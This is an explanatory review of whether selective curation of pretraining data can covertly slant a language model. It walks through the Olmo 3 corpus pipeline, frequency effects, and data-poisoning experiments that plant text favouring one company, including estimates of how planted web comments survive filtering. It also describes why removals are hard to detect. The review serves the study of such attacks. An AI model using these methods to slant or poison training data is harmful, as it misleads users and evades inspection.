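# Can selective curation of pretraining data give a language model a covert slant?

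## The question, the terms and how a pretraining corpus is put together

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its developers train it on a corpus, a collection of documents that can run to trillions of tokens, most of them copied from the public web. People and programs assemble the corpus by keeping some documents, discarding many more, and deciding how often the ones they keep appear in training. This work is called corpus curation.

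Developers curate pretraining data mainly to make models more capable, but the same work could be used to persuade. Someone who wanted a model to treat a subject from one side, without anyone noticing, could change how often two things appear together in the corpus or leave out documents that give a different account. This would be less risky than adding false statements, which anyone can check, because every sentence that remained could be true. The first question is whether such curation would make the model bring up different facts and present them differently. Two separate questions are whether the effect would outlast the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and who would be in a position to find out.

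### Salience, framing and agenda-setting

The vocabulary for such effects comes from research on newspapers and television. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) describes raising the salience of a piece of information as making it "more noticeable, meaningful, or memorable to audiences". A writer can do this by placing the information prominently, repeating it or tying it to familiar symbols. The counterpart for a language model is how readily it mentions something when a subject comes up, which researchers can measure as a probability or as a share of its answers.

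Entman writes that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", in a way that promotes a particular definition of a problem, explanation of its causes, moral judgement or remedy. His example is the cold-war frame in American news, which presented foreign civil wars as problems, blamed them on communist rebels, condemned the rebels as aggressors and recommended supporting the other side. Framing does not require false statements. For example, *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) describes two answers to a question about regulation, one emphasizing consumer protection and accountability and the other compliance costs and lost flexibility, and both are defensible on the facts. Entman also held that omitting an interpretation can matter as much as including one, because people who know little about the alternatives respond to the version in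 front of them.

Agenda-setting theory, which Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw proposed in 1972, links the emphasis that mass media place on issues to the importance that audiences attach to them (Weiss, 2009, *Agenda-Setting Theory*). Scholars at first separated this effect from influence over opinions, but later found the distinction hard to maintain. In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs distinguished an agenda of issues from an agenda of attributes, meaning the traits of an issue that coverage stresses or passes over. The agenda of attributes is close to framing. McCombs also insisted that the word "agenda" is descriptive and implies no plan, because a newspaper's agenda results from countless daily decisions by many people. A corpus can likewise lean heavily to one side without anyone having intended it. Whether that lean influences human readers is a further question,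 which experiments on readers test separately.

### From the web to a finished model

The running example is a dam that brought jobs to a poor region and whose reservoir drove villagers off their land. Both accounts are true, and the web has many documents on each. At which points in building a corpus could a choice favour documents about the jobs over documents about the displaced villagers?

Most developers describe their data only in outline. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, is an exception. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents how a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters was built, from collecting web pages to training the finished assistant, and the data and code are public. Other developers' recipes differ in detail but usually follow the same order of steps.

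Collection begins with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches. For web text, the Olmo team took 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with a cut-off at the end of 2024. For academic papers, it ran its own crawler, starting from academic sites and paper repositories. Many sites turn crawlers away with a notice in a file named robots.txt, limits on traffic or legal terms. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, note that these barriers shape which pages a crawl contains. If the regional newspaper that covered the evictions blocks crawlers and the power company's press office does not, the corpus leans towards jobs even if no developer has made a decision about dams. The cut-off date can have a similar effect, since a corpus that ended in the year the turbines started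 would include coverage of the opening ceremony but not of the later court cases.

The next step is text extraction. A saved page is mostly code, so software strips out menus, layout and scripts and keeps the readable text. Someone has to decide what counts as readable text. When Graf and colleagues simulated placing comments on web pages, about 72% of the comments remained in the text extracted by the tool that Olmo 3 uses, but none of the content of automated advertisements did. An extractor that dropped comments would keep a positive article about the dam and lose the angry replies below it.

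The Olmo team then removed sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content, documents that were very short or very long, and pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and kept only English text. These filters cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. A blocklist is the crudest tool in the process, since adding one line removes an entire site. But the language filter may have a larger effect in practice, even without any ill will, because the villagers' association, unlike a power company looking for foreign investors, probably doesn't publish in English.

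Deduplication reduced the Olmo web corpus from 38.8 billion documents to 9.7 billion. The team deleted exact copies, then near-copies, then long passages that recurred across documents. It kept the version with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-copies, so a publisher who lightly edits an old page can replace the original in the corpus. If three hundred sites reprint a press release word for word, only one copy remains, but three hundred thorough rewrites would all remain. Ettinger and colleagues knew that the number of copies carries some information about quality, but deliberately discarded it so that they could later repeat documents of their choosing. This gives the developer much more control over how often the model trains on a document, because that frequency depends much less on how many copies are on the web.

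A quality classifier, a small program that scores documents by their likeness to examples of good text, largely does that choosing. For Olmo 3, the good examples came from question-and-answer posts and from collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, and the bad ones were a sample of ordinary web text. Whoever picks the examples decides what counts as quality. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, whose good examples were books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to, and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. In opinion pieces, first- or second-person pronouns lowered the score by about 5 percentage points, and doubling the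 length raised it by about 9. The scores also did not correspond to ratings of news sources for factual reliability. The filter is old and Olmo 3's examples are different, so these figures do not apply to Olmo 3, but the mechanism does. A classifier of this kind would score a villager's short, first-person account of losing a house below a long, impersonal report on regional employment, even if nobody who built it had a view about the dam.

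Mixture weights come next. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey, give the standard formulation. Divide the corpus into n domains, such as web pages, code and encyclopedias, and give each domain a weight *k*ᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1. The weight is the probability that the next training text comes from that domain, so the model learns from the blend

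P = *k*₁P₁ + *k*₂P₂ + … + *k*ₙPₙ,

where Pᵢ is the distribution of text within domain i. Doubling a weight doubles how often the model meets that domain's associations, with no change to any document.

The Olmo team chose the weights by training many tiny models on different blends and measuring them on a set of test tasks. It then fitted a statistical model that predicts scores from weights, and picked the blend with the best predicted average. That blend contained a much larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web does. Political or social balance was not among the criteria. When the team switched to tests that stressed question answering, mathematics or coding, it got blends suited to those tests. Choosing the tests is therefore a way of choosing the corpus, and is less conspicuous than editing the weights by hand.

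Two accounts of the same dam would fall under the same topic, so weighting whole topics cannot favor one over the other, but upsampling within a topic can. The Olmo team sorted its web documents into 24 topics and split each topic into 20 tiers by quality score. In Ettinger and colleagues' illustrative example, the rule drops the lowest-scoring 40% of documents and includes the top 5% seven times. If employment reports were in the top tier and villagers' testimony near the bottom, this rule alone would include the reports seven times and delete the testimony. About 3.15 billion of the initial 252.6 billion web documents, or one in eighty, contributed to the final mix.

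Midtraining comes at the end of training the base model, which is the model before it is trained to act as an assistant. After 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, Olmo 3 was trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material, and then more briefly on long documents. Because the midtraining corpus is about 59 times smaller than the general one, a document that appears once makes up about 59 times as large a share of it. Much of the material is synthetic, meaning that other models wrote it. One portion consists of multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote from Reddit threads. A slant could enter through the instructions given to the writing model. If it were told to write questions about output and employment, the villages would be left out without anyone deleting a document.

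Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns from example answers. In preference training, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Olmo 3 adds reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, many of which a program can check. A developer could slant any of these stages directly, with far less work than reworking trillions of tokens. These stages can also counteract a slant from pretraining. Example answers that regularly weigh drawbacks against benefits may lead the model to mention the villages again, provided the base model has learned about them. Chen and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that mixtures with too much narrow or biased material make later safety training harder. An experiment that tests only the base model cannot show which of these happens.

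### How document counts become answers

The reason to expect any effect lies in the training objective. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that in fact came next. Suppose that many documents contain the words "the dam is best known for", that a share q of them continue with jobs, and that the rest continue with displaced villages. If the model gives jobs the probability p, and villages 1 − p, its average loss at that point is

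L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The loss is lowest where q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), that is, where p = q. A model that minimises its loss therefore reproduces the shares in its corpus, and the formula has no term for truth or importance that would change them.

Now put numbers on the dam. A developer has 10,000 true documents about it, half on jobs and half on displaced villages.

| What the developer does | Jobs documents the model sees | Village documents the model sees | Share on jobs |
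|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Drops 60% of the village documents | 5,000 | 2,000 | 71% |
| Shows the jobs documents 2.5 times on average | 12,500 | 5,000 | 71% |
| Drops all the village documents | 5,000 | 0 | 100% |

Dropping 3,000 documents raises the jobs frame's share from 50% to 71% without adding any text. Making 2.5 passes over the jobs documents gives the same odds of 2.5 to 1 without removing anything. That much repetition would not look odd, since it is well under the seven passes that Ettinger and colleagues allow for their best text. A list of the distinct documents would still show 5,000 on each side.

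Total exclusion differs in kind from thinning. After thinning, 2,000 documents still describe the evictions, and a user who asks what happened to the people in the valley will probably hear about them. The slant mainly affects what the model mentions unprompted. With no village documents left, q equals 1 and the loss reduces to −ln p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1. Training then pushes the model towards jobs with no opposing examples. No wording of the question can recover facts missing from the training data, so the model could guess from other dams that people must have moved, but it could not name the villages.

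Real models depart from these ratios in both directions. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports an experiment in which every problem appeared in the corpus exactly twice, once with a correct answer and once with a corrupted one. Pure frequency matching would give the correct answer 50% of the time. A model with 86 million parameters reached 59.0% when the errors were random, while models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters did no better than chance. Training can therefore favour one answer over another even when both appear equally often, but this offers little protection in the dam example, because neither account is an error.

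Learning can also be abrupt. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) finds that models may suddenly pick up a body of knowledge once its share of the mixture passes a threshold, which depends on the size of the model. Thinning that pushed the village documents below such a threshold could work almost like exclusion. Repeating a document also has a limited effect, because a second or third pass teaches a model less than a new document would. The slant in the output also depends on how the system picks its words. A system that always takes the most likely continuation would open with jobs every time, whether the probability of that opening was 51% or 71%. The 71% is therefore best read as an indication of the slant's direction and rough size.

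### Who acts, and who fails to notice

Three kinds of actor could produce such a slant. The developer who curates the data can remove, repeat and weight text, and choose the classifiers and tests. A publisher or a state can influence what text exists to be collected. It can publish large volumes of text in its favour, close its archives to crawlers or, if it has the power, keep rival accounts from appearing at all. It need never deal with the developer, and it may have human readers in mind rather than models. An outsider who plants text has the least control. Graf and colleagues describe an attacker with no access to the training pipeline, who posts comments on other people's websites and hopes that some survive crawling and filtering. Such an attacker can add text but can seldom remove any. Planting text to change a model's behaviour is called data poisoning, and experiments with rival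 companies show that it can work.

Whether a slant is "undetectable" depends on who is looking. A user sees only one answer or a few. If every statement in them is true, fact-checking won't reveal the slant, and a user who doesn't already know about the displaced villages won't notice that they were left out.

Someone who tests the model has a better chance of detecting a slant. A tester can ask it hundreds of questions about dams, count how often jobs come first, and compare the result with other models. But it is hard to say what the count should have been. In the example, 50% is the natural standard only because the corpus began with equal halves; for a real dam, no one knows the right proportion. Finding the cause is even harder. Camargo gives a short proof that any pattern of answers could come from a model whose weights produce it, or from a different model whose operator adjusts the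 word probabilities as it answers. The proof has no experiment behind it, but it holds for anyone who sees only the outputs. Hidden instructions or post-training could also explain the answers, so a tester can find a clear slant and still be unable to trace it to the corpus.

Access to the corpus does not guarantee that an inspector will find the cause of a slant, because the corpus is too large to read and a search can find only text that is still there. The 7,000 remaining documents contain no sign of the 3,000 that were removed, and in the Olmo pipeline those 3,000 would have been hard to distinguish from the more than 240 billion others removed for ordinary reasons. To detect the removal, an inspector needs the unfiltered collection. An inspector could in principle reconstruct it for Olmo 3, because Common Crawl and the team's code are public. If a developer publishes neither data nor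 code, an inspector can examine only the finished model.

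## How often a corpus mentions something and what the model then prefers

If a model reproduces the proportions of its training text, it should treat the names that appear most often in that text as the most prominent. Testing this requires counting names across the entire corpus. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the Olmo models, whose training corpus, Dolma, is public.

### Counting two thousand names

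Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's training data, including the midtraining text and the long documents. They drew 25,000 entities from Wikidata, a public database, with 5,000 each of people, places, organisations, works of art and products. They used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States, which is also an ordinary English word. They then counted how often each entity's name and remaining aliases occurred, and kept the 200 most frequent and 200 least frequent entities of each type, 2,000 in all.

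They asked two finished Olmo assistants, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, how popular these entities were. In one prompt, they asked for a score between 0 and 1,000 and averaged three replies. In the other, they named two entities, asked which was more popular, and took the majority answer from three replies. They then ranked the entities from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity a strength *s* such that entity i is judged more popular than entity j with probability *s*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). They used Wikipedia page views from July 2015 to the end of 2024 as a measure of fame outside the corpus.

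The table gives rank correlations with the corpus counts, averaged over the five types. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relation.

| Entities | Wikipedia page views | Score, 7B | Score, 32B | Pairwise, 7B | Pairwise, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.755 | 0.614 | 0.753 | 0.737 | 0.795 |
| 1,000 most mentioned | 0.408 | 0.302 | 0.358 | 0.450 | 0.509 |
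| 1,000 least mentioned | 0.101 | 0.235 | 0.243 | 0.283 | 0.308 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow the corpus more closely than they follow page views. Their figures allow only an indirect check of this, because they compare both the judgements and the page views with the corpus counts, but never with each other. If the judgements reflected only the fame that page views measure, they could hardly correlate with the counts more strongly than page views do. Over all 2,000 names, the smaller model's judgements correlate with the counts less strongly than page views do, and the larger model's best result is only slightly stronger. For the least-mentioned names, the pairwise judgements correlate with the counts about three times as strongly as page views do. The judgements about obscure names therefore seem to reflect the corpus weakly, though page views may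 simply be a poor measure of fame for such names. The figures in the top row are high partly because the sample contains only the two extremes.

A model's knowledge that something is famous becomes a slant only when it affects answers to other questions. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports tests of 22 models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, in which models tended to choose a well-known wrong answer over a less-known right one. In one case, the right answer was Marie de' Medici, but a model chose Marguerite of Valois, whose Wikipedia page has far more readers. The tests measured popularity by page views, so they cannot separate the effect of the corpus from that of fame in general.

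### Names that occur together

Slanted curation changes what a corpus mentions a subject together with, as well as how often it mentions the subject. A common measure of association, pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words i and j share a stretch of text with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(i, j) = log [*P*ᵢⱼ / (*P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)].

Suppose that half the documents about the dam concern jobs and half concern displaced villages. Doubling all of them leaves both associations where they were, because the joint count and the count for the dam rise together. Doubling only the jobs documents raises the dam's association with jobs by ln(4/3), or about 0.29, and lowers its association with villages by ln(3/2), or about 0.41, although every village document is still there. (This assumes that "jobs" and "villages" are common enough elsewhere for their own totals to stay about the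 same.)

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the effect of such joint mentions inside the model. A model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that its layers transform one after another. Take the sentence "Miles Davis plays the", which a model completes with "trumpet". Let **s** be the vector for Miles Davis in a middle layer and **o** the final vector from which the model reads off "trumpet". Many complicated steps lie between the two, but for some relations one simple formula,

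**o** ≈ *W***s** + **b**,

gives nearly the same result for every musician. Merullo and colleagues estimated *W* and **b** from eight examples for each of about two dozen factual relations, such as countries and their capitals.

The researchers used a score called causality to check whether the formula captures something the model depends on. They used the formula to calculate how the vector for Miles Davis would have to change for the answer to become "guitar", then made that change and checked whether the model answered "guitar". Causality is the share of such edits that succeed.

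In the Olmo models, causality correlated at 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects occurred together, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object frequency. This is probably because only a joint mention trains the link. A text about Miles Davis that doesn't mention the trumpet can't help the model connect the two, and most texts about trumpets are about somebody else. In the 7-billion-parameter model, causality typically exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the threshold was about 4,000. The timing of those mentions during training made no difference.

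A model can know a fact even when its count is low. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average, yet the larger model named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples to follow, although causality was only 44%. Merullo and colleagues tested only facts with a definite answer. They left out looser associations, such as the one between pilots and men, which are closer to framing.

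Associations can also form between words that never appear together. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied why language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. They deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from the co-occurrence statistics of English Wikipedia and computed word vectors from the rest. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because enough seasonal words remained to place each one. "Ski", for example, appears more often with December than with August. The team also proved that deleting a fixed number of pairs matters less as the number of such words grows. Both results concern simple word vectors rather than full language models. Still, someone who deleted every sentence linking the dam to evictions might leave enough text about resettlement housing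 and compensation claims for the model to make the connection. The model could not infer the name of a flooded village this way if every mention of it were deleted.

### Changing the counts

Famous things differ from obscure ones in more than how often they are mentioned, so only experiments that change the text can show what frequency itself does. For *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) went back to early checkpoints of two Olmo 2 models, edited the documents that came next in training, and trained again from there. They chose facts that the models had originally learned during that stretch, such as the capital of a country. When they replaced every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, between 0.5% and 4.7% of the text, the models got fewer of those facts right, but accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if the models had always given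 the most common answer. The learning disappeared only when the team replaced every document that mentioned either half, up to 44% of the text. When they instead added mentions of both halves together from later in training, the models learned those facts sooner.

The edits covered only a short stretch of training, so earlier documents may explain part of what the models still knew. Exclusion was still difficult in practice, because removing the documents that state a connection outright removed little text but didn't fully suppress the connection. Suppressing it completely required removing a large part of the text.

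Another of their experiments comes closer to slant. Language models more readily link "he" to some occupations and "she" to others. Nadkarni and colleagues found documents that mentioned these occupations and changed the pronouns to the less stereotyped gender, even where a pronoun didn't refer to the person with that job. After retraining, both models showed less of the stereotype. Changing which words appeared together was enough to reduce it, without adding any claim about who is suited to which job.

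Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, tracked the effect of frequency throughout training. Their models answered questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about fifteen times the area, but France appears about three times as often in the Olmo 2 corpus. The team trained small models, with 163 million parameters, on ordinary web text plus a little synthetic text that stated correct comparisons. At regular intervals they checked whether each country's frequency in the text, its position in the question, or its actual size best predicted the answers.

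Early in training, the models tended to choose the country that appeared more often in their training text. Later they chose by the countries' position in the question, and eventually by their size, provided that synthetic comparisons made up at least 0.1% of the text. To test whether frequency caused the early preference, Chan and colleagues selected web text in which all countries appeared about equally often. The preference became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when they balanced the synthetic text too. The models also learned to answer correctly sooner.

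The habit weakened during training, but late in training, models that had learned from the ordinary, uneven text were still more accurate when the right answer was also the more frequent name. The same order of phases appears in Olmo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. At the earliest public checkpoint of the largest one, frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller or lower of two things, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. The evidence from the Olmo 2 models is only observational, because the team did not retrain them on altered text. In the small models, choosing text to equalise how often countries were mentioned also changed its subject matter, which may account for some of the effect.

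When the questions were about people's birth years rather than countries, the synthetic text had a large influence on the frequency phase, although it was only a thousandth of the total. Chan and colleagues suggest that this is because web text mentions people much less often than countries. A small covert addition may therefore have a large effect on a subject that few people write about. More training can teach the model to use a country's true area instead of frequency, but a question of slant, such as whether jobs or villages should come first in an account of a dam, has no true answer for the model to learn.

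### Learning what is not said

Slanting a model by omission depends on the model drawing conclusions from what it never reads. Linguists have studied a version of this problem in children. English speakers say "she donated the books to the library" and find "she donated the library the books" odd, though nobody tells them to avoid it. According to the theory of statistical preemption, they learn this by repeatedly hearing the established form where the other would have worked equally well. Under the rival theory, entrenchment, hearing a verb often in any form makes new uses of it sound wrong.

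In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested both theories on language models by measuring surprisal, −log₂ *P*, which is high when a model gives a word a low probability. In Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, surprisal was 2.41 bits higher per word for the unusual form of a verb than for the usual form when the verb was strongly tied to one construction. For verbs that people use freely in both forms, the difference was 0.33 bits. Among verbs of equal overall frequency, the difference was 2.36 bits for those with a clear established alternative and 0.91 bits for those without one. Having an established alternative therefore made much more difference than exposure to the verb alone.

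Guo and colleagues also varied how often each form appeared. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further), an older model with 124 million parameters, on sets of 5,000 sentences. For ten verbs, tripling the established form widened the gap by 0.73 bits, making the unusual form about 1.7 times less probable per word relative to the usual one. Making both forms equally common narrowed the gap by 0.43 bits, and tripling the unusual form narrowed it by only 0.29 bits. Preemption theory predicts this asymmetry. However, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-2's original training already favoured the established forms, so extra examples of them reinforced an existing preference.

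Fine-tuning also adjusts a model that already knows English, and Guo and colleagues regard training from scratch on edited text as the stronger test of how such preferences arise. Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues did that in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (2025), using small models and 88 million words. They studied the tendency to put the shorter phrase first, as in "gave it to the boy who signed up for class". In a model trained on the unedited text, relative length correlated with the choice of form at −0.43, where a more negative figure means a stronger preference for short phrases first. Showing every such sentence in both forms weakened the correlation to −0.33, and removing all such sentences weakened it to −0.24. It reached about zero only when the team reversed every such sentence. Much of the preference came from other sentences,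 since English generally puts short phrases early. The preference also faded when the team reordered whole sentences throughout the corpus to put long phrases first.

These results apply only partly to framing. The two forms of "donate" say the same thing and a speaker has to choose one, but an account of a dam can mention both the jobs and the villages. Frequent reports about the jobs therefore don't suggest that mentioning the villages would be odd. The exposure was also much more concentrated in Guo and colleagues' experiment, which gave a small, already trained model thousands of sentences about a few verbs. A curator's changes to the pretraining text on one subject would be spread through trillions of tokens.

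The competition between continuations at any single point in a text does carry over, since making one more likely makes the others less likely. The results of Yao and colleagues also fit the idea that a model could infer from text about other dams that people had to move, even if its corpus contained nothing about these villages.

### The brand a model names and the brand it recommends

Pretraining counts largely fail to explain which brands finished assistants prefer. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product and service. The models most often said Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one and then say which they would pick. Similarly, they most often named Chrome but picked Firefox, and named WhatsApp but picked Signal. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of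 the 42 categories, and only 31% of a model's picks were the brand it usually named. The total number of mentions in the corpus cannot explain this difference, because the same model, trained on the same text, gave both answers.

The words that appear near a brand's name in the corpus might explain part of it. When Parikh gave the base model of Tulu 3, another open system, the opening "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", it continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts. After "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10. Pretraining had evidently linked Firefox more with recommendations and Chrome more with being well known. Parikh did not count the brands in the pretraining text, so it is still a guess that Firefox appears more often in advice.

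The largest change came during preference training. Parikh gave successive versions of three open models the same short lists of brands and measured how likely each version was to pick each brand. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers made little difference, but preference training with DPO then raised the share of the recommended brand over the famous one by 24 percentage points in Olmo 3 7B, 16 in Olmo 3.1 32B and 11 in Tulu 3 8B. Yet the preference data hardly mentioned these brands. A search of 260,000 Olmo 3 preference pairs for recommendation requests in the 26 categories found the model's eventual pick in three answers marked as better and one marked as worse.

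Parikh suspects that these preferences come from the models that judge which answer is better. In Tulu 3, where GPT-4o rated the answers, DPO moved the picks 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends. A similar test on the Olmo models found no clear shift towards the recommendations of the model that had written many of their preferred answers. Preferences also changed for things other than brands. When Olmo 3 7B was asked to choose a sauce, the probability that it picked pesto rose from 5% in the base model to 67% after DPO.

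The stage at which this happens is uncertain. All three models come from one laboratory, and in Olmo 3 7B the probabilities moved during DPO, but the model's written answers did not change until the reinforcement learning that followed. The result still weakens any direct inference from corpus counts to an assistant's recommendations. It also means that post-training data could change a recommendation even if a search of that data for the brand name finds almost nothing.

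### What frequency fixes

Commercial assistants can leave a brand out of their recommendations even when they learned about it in training. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked six assistants for up to five brands in each of five product categories, 40 times per model and category, with web search switched off. L.L.Bean never appeared in the lists of hiking jackets, and Craftsman never appeared in the lists of cordless drills. When the prompts described a plausible shopper whom the brand might suit, Craftsman appeared in 35% of the lists and L.L.Bean in 5%. When the prompts included phrases from the brands' own marketing, Craftsman appeared in 81% and L.L.Bean in 89%.

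The developers do not publish their training text, so Malthouse and colleagues could compare the recommendations only with public measures of attention. The number of Google searches for a brand was the best predictor, while advertising spending and Wikipedia page views added little. These are correlations, and something else, such as consumer interest, may drive the searches, the training text and the recommendations.

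How often a corpus mentions something most strongly affects whether the model can recall it at all, since a model can't recall what the corpus leaves out entirely unless other text implies it. Among the things a model does know, the proportions in the corpus influence which ones the base model tends to produce, most strongly early in training and where no correct answer later overrides them. These proportions don't determine what the finished assistant recommends. In the dam example, preference training could undo or deepen the slant created by removing some of the village documents, even if its data never mentioned dams.

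## Planted comparisons between rival companies

Parikh's tests showed that preference training can change which brand an assistant recommends. Other researchers have instead planted text favouring one company in the pretraining data, then checked how much of the preference remained after post-training. Most research on data poisoning concerns backdoors, which need a trigger. These experiments are closer to slanted curation because the researchers tried to give the model a general preference that any user could encounter.

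### The first test

Zhang, Rando and colleagues ran the first such test in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained five models, with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, with planted text making up 0.1% of the tokens. They chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual pairs, such as Mont Blanc and Mount Everest. They picked the favoured product in each pair at random, but always favoured the wrong answer in the factual pairs.

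GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each pair. The team planted 40 with answers favouring the chosen side and kept the other 10 for testing. The planted documents looked like conversations between a user and an assistant. They used the formats of five existing chatbots, none of which matched the format the models would learn in post-training.

After training the models on clean data with SFT and DPO, Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities the models assigned to two sentences that differed only in the order of the names, such as "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" and its reverse. The poisoned models preferred the planted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The team reports the increases only in a bar chart whose scale ends at 25 percentage points, and saw no clear pattern by model size. In one sample answer, the finished 7-billion-parameter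 model said that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave a false area for each.

The team tested these preferences only at the 0.1% rate. It also found an effect at 0.001%, but for a backdoor that made the model write gibberish. The team did not measure the preferences before post-training, so we can't tell how much of the original effect post-training removed.

### From a comment to a training corpus

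Zhang's team put its text straight into the training data. Graf and colleagues first estimated how likely an outsider's text is to get that far, taking public comments on other people's web pages as the example. They ran the estimate on saved pages and posted nothing on live sites. It is a product of three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page carries comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

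= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

The first number comes from 181,857 pages in a recent Common Crawl snapshot, of which 3.4% had comments. The second is the share of planted comments that remained after text extraction. The third combines three of Olmo 3's filters. Rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages with planted comments, the language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of the pages that remained. The result is about 0.13%, or one page in 750.

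What the comments said had little effect on whether a page passed the filters. With their original comments, 7.2% of the pages survived filtering, and with the planted comments 5.5% did, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. Rewording the planted comments in response to the filters' output did not significantly improve survival either. The filters evaluate whole pages, and a comment of about 38 words is usually a small part of a page.

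Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, Olmo 3's corpus. To reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to post on every page with comments in the crawl, which would be a vast undertaking. The figure also includes pages where a visitor needs an account to comment. In a larger sample from the same snapshot, only about 23% of the pages with comments accepted them without an account, and counting only those pages would lower the estimate to about 0.03%. But the 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, most of which never reach the corpus, so the share of the finished corpus could be higher.

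Both percentages also count documents, while the doses in the training experiments are shares of tokens. A 50-token comment makes up only 5% of a 1,000-token page, so planted text would make up a much smaller share of tokens than of documents. The inclusion estimate therefore doesn't show that an attacker could reach the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues used.

### Three pairs of companies

For their training experiment, Graf and colleagues reused three of Zhang's pairs: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions and answers covering reasons such as safety, cost and comfort, then planted 40 and kept 20 for testing. Each model's training data included planted text about only one pair, which made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter,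 or about 52 billion tokens for the largest.

The score, again based on likelihood, is the share of test questions on which the model assigns a higher probability to the answer favouring the planted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model without a preference would score about 50%. The largest base model scored 52.5% when trained on clean data and 71.5% with 0.1% planted text.

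The team then ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on every model, using clean example answers from the chat and safety portions of Olmo 3's training data. Afterward, the largest clean model scored 51.3% and the largest poisoned model scored 54.0%. For each planting rate, the table shows the gain in percentage points over a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | After SFT, 0.001% | After SFT, 0.01% | After SFT, 0.1% |
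|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

At the highest planting rate, the base models gained about the same at every size, but fine-tuning removed more of the gain from the larger ones. The smallest model kept about 40% of its gain and the largest about 14%. The remaining gains in the two largest models are hard to tell from noise because they were measured on three pairs of companies with 20 test questions each, and they do not increase with the amount of planted text. In the 709-million-parameter model, the gain left after fine-tuning was smaller with a hundred times more planted text.

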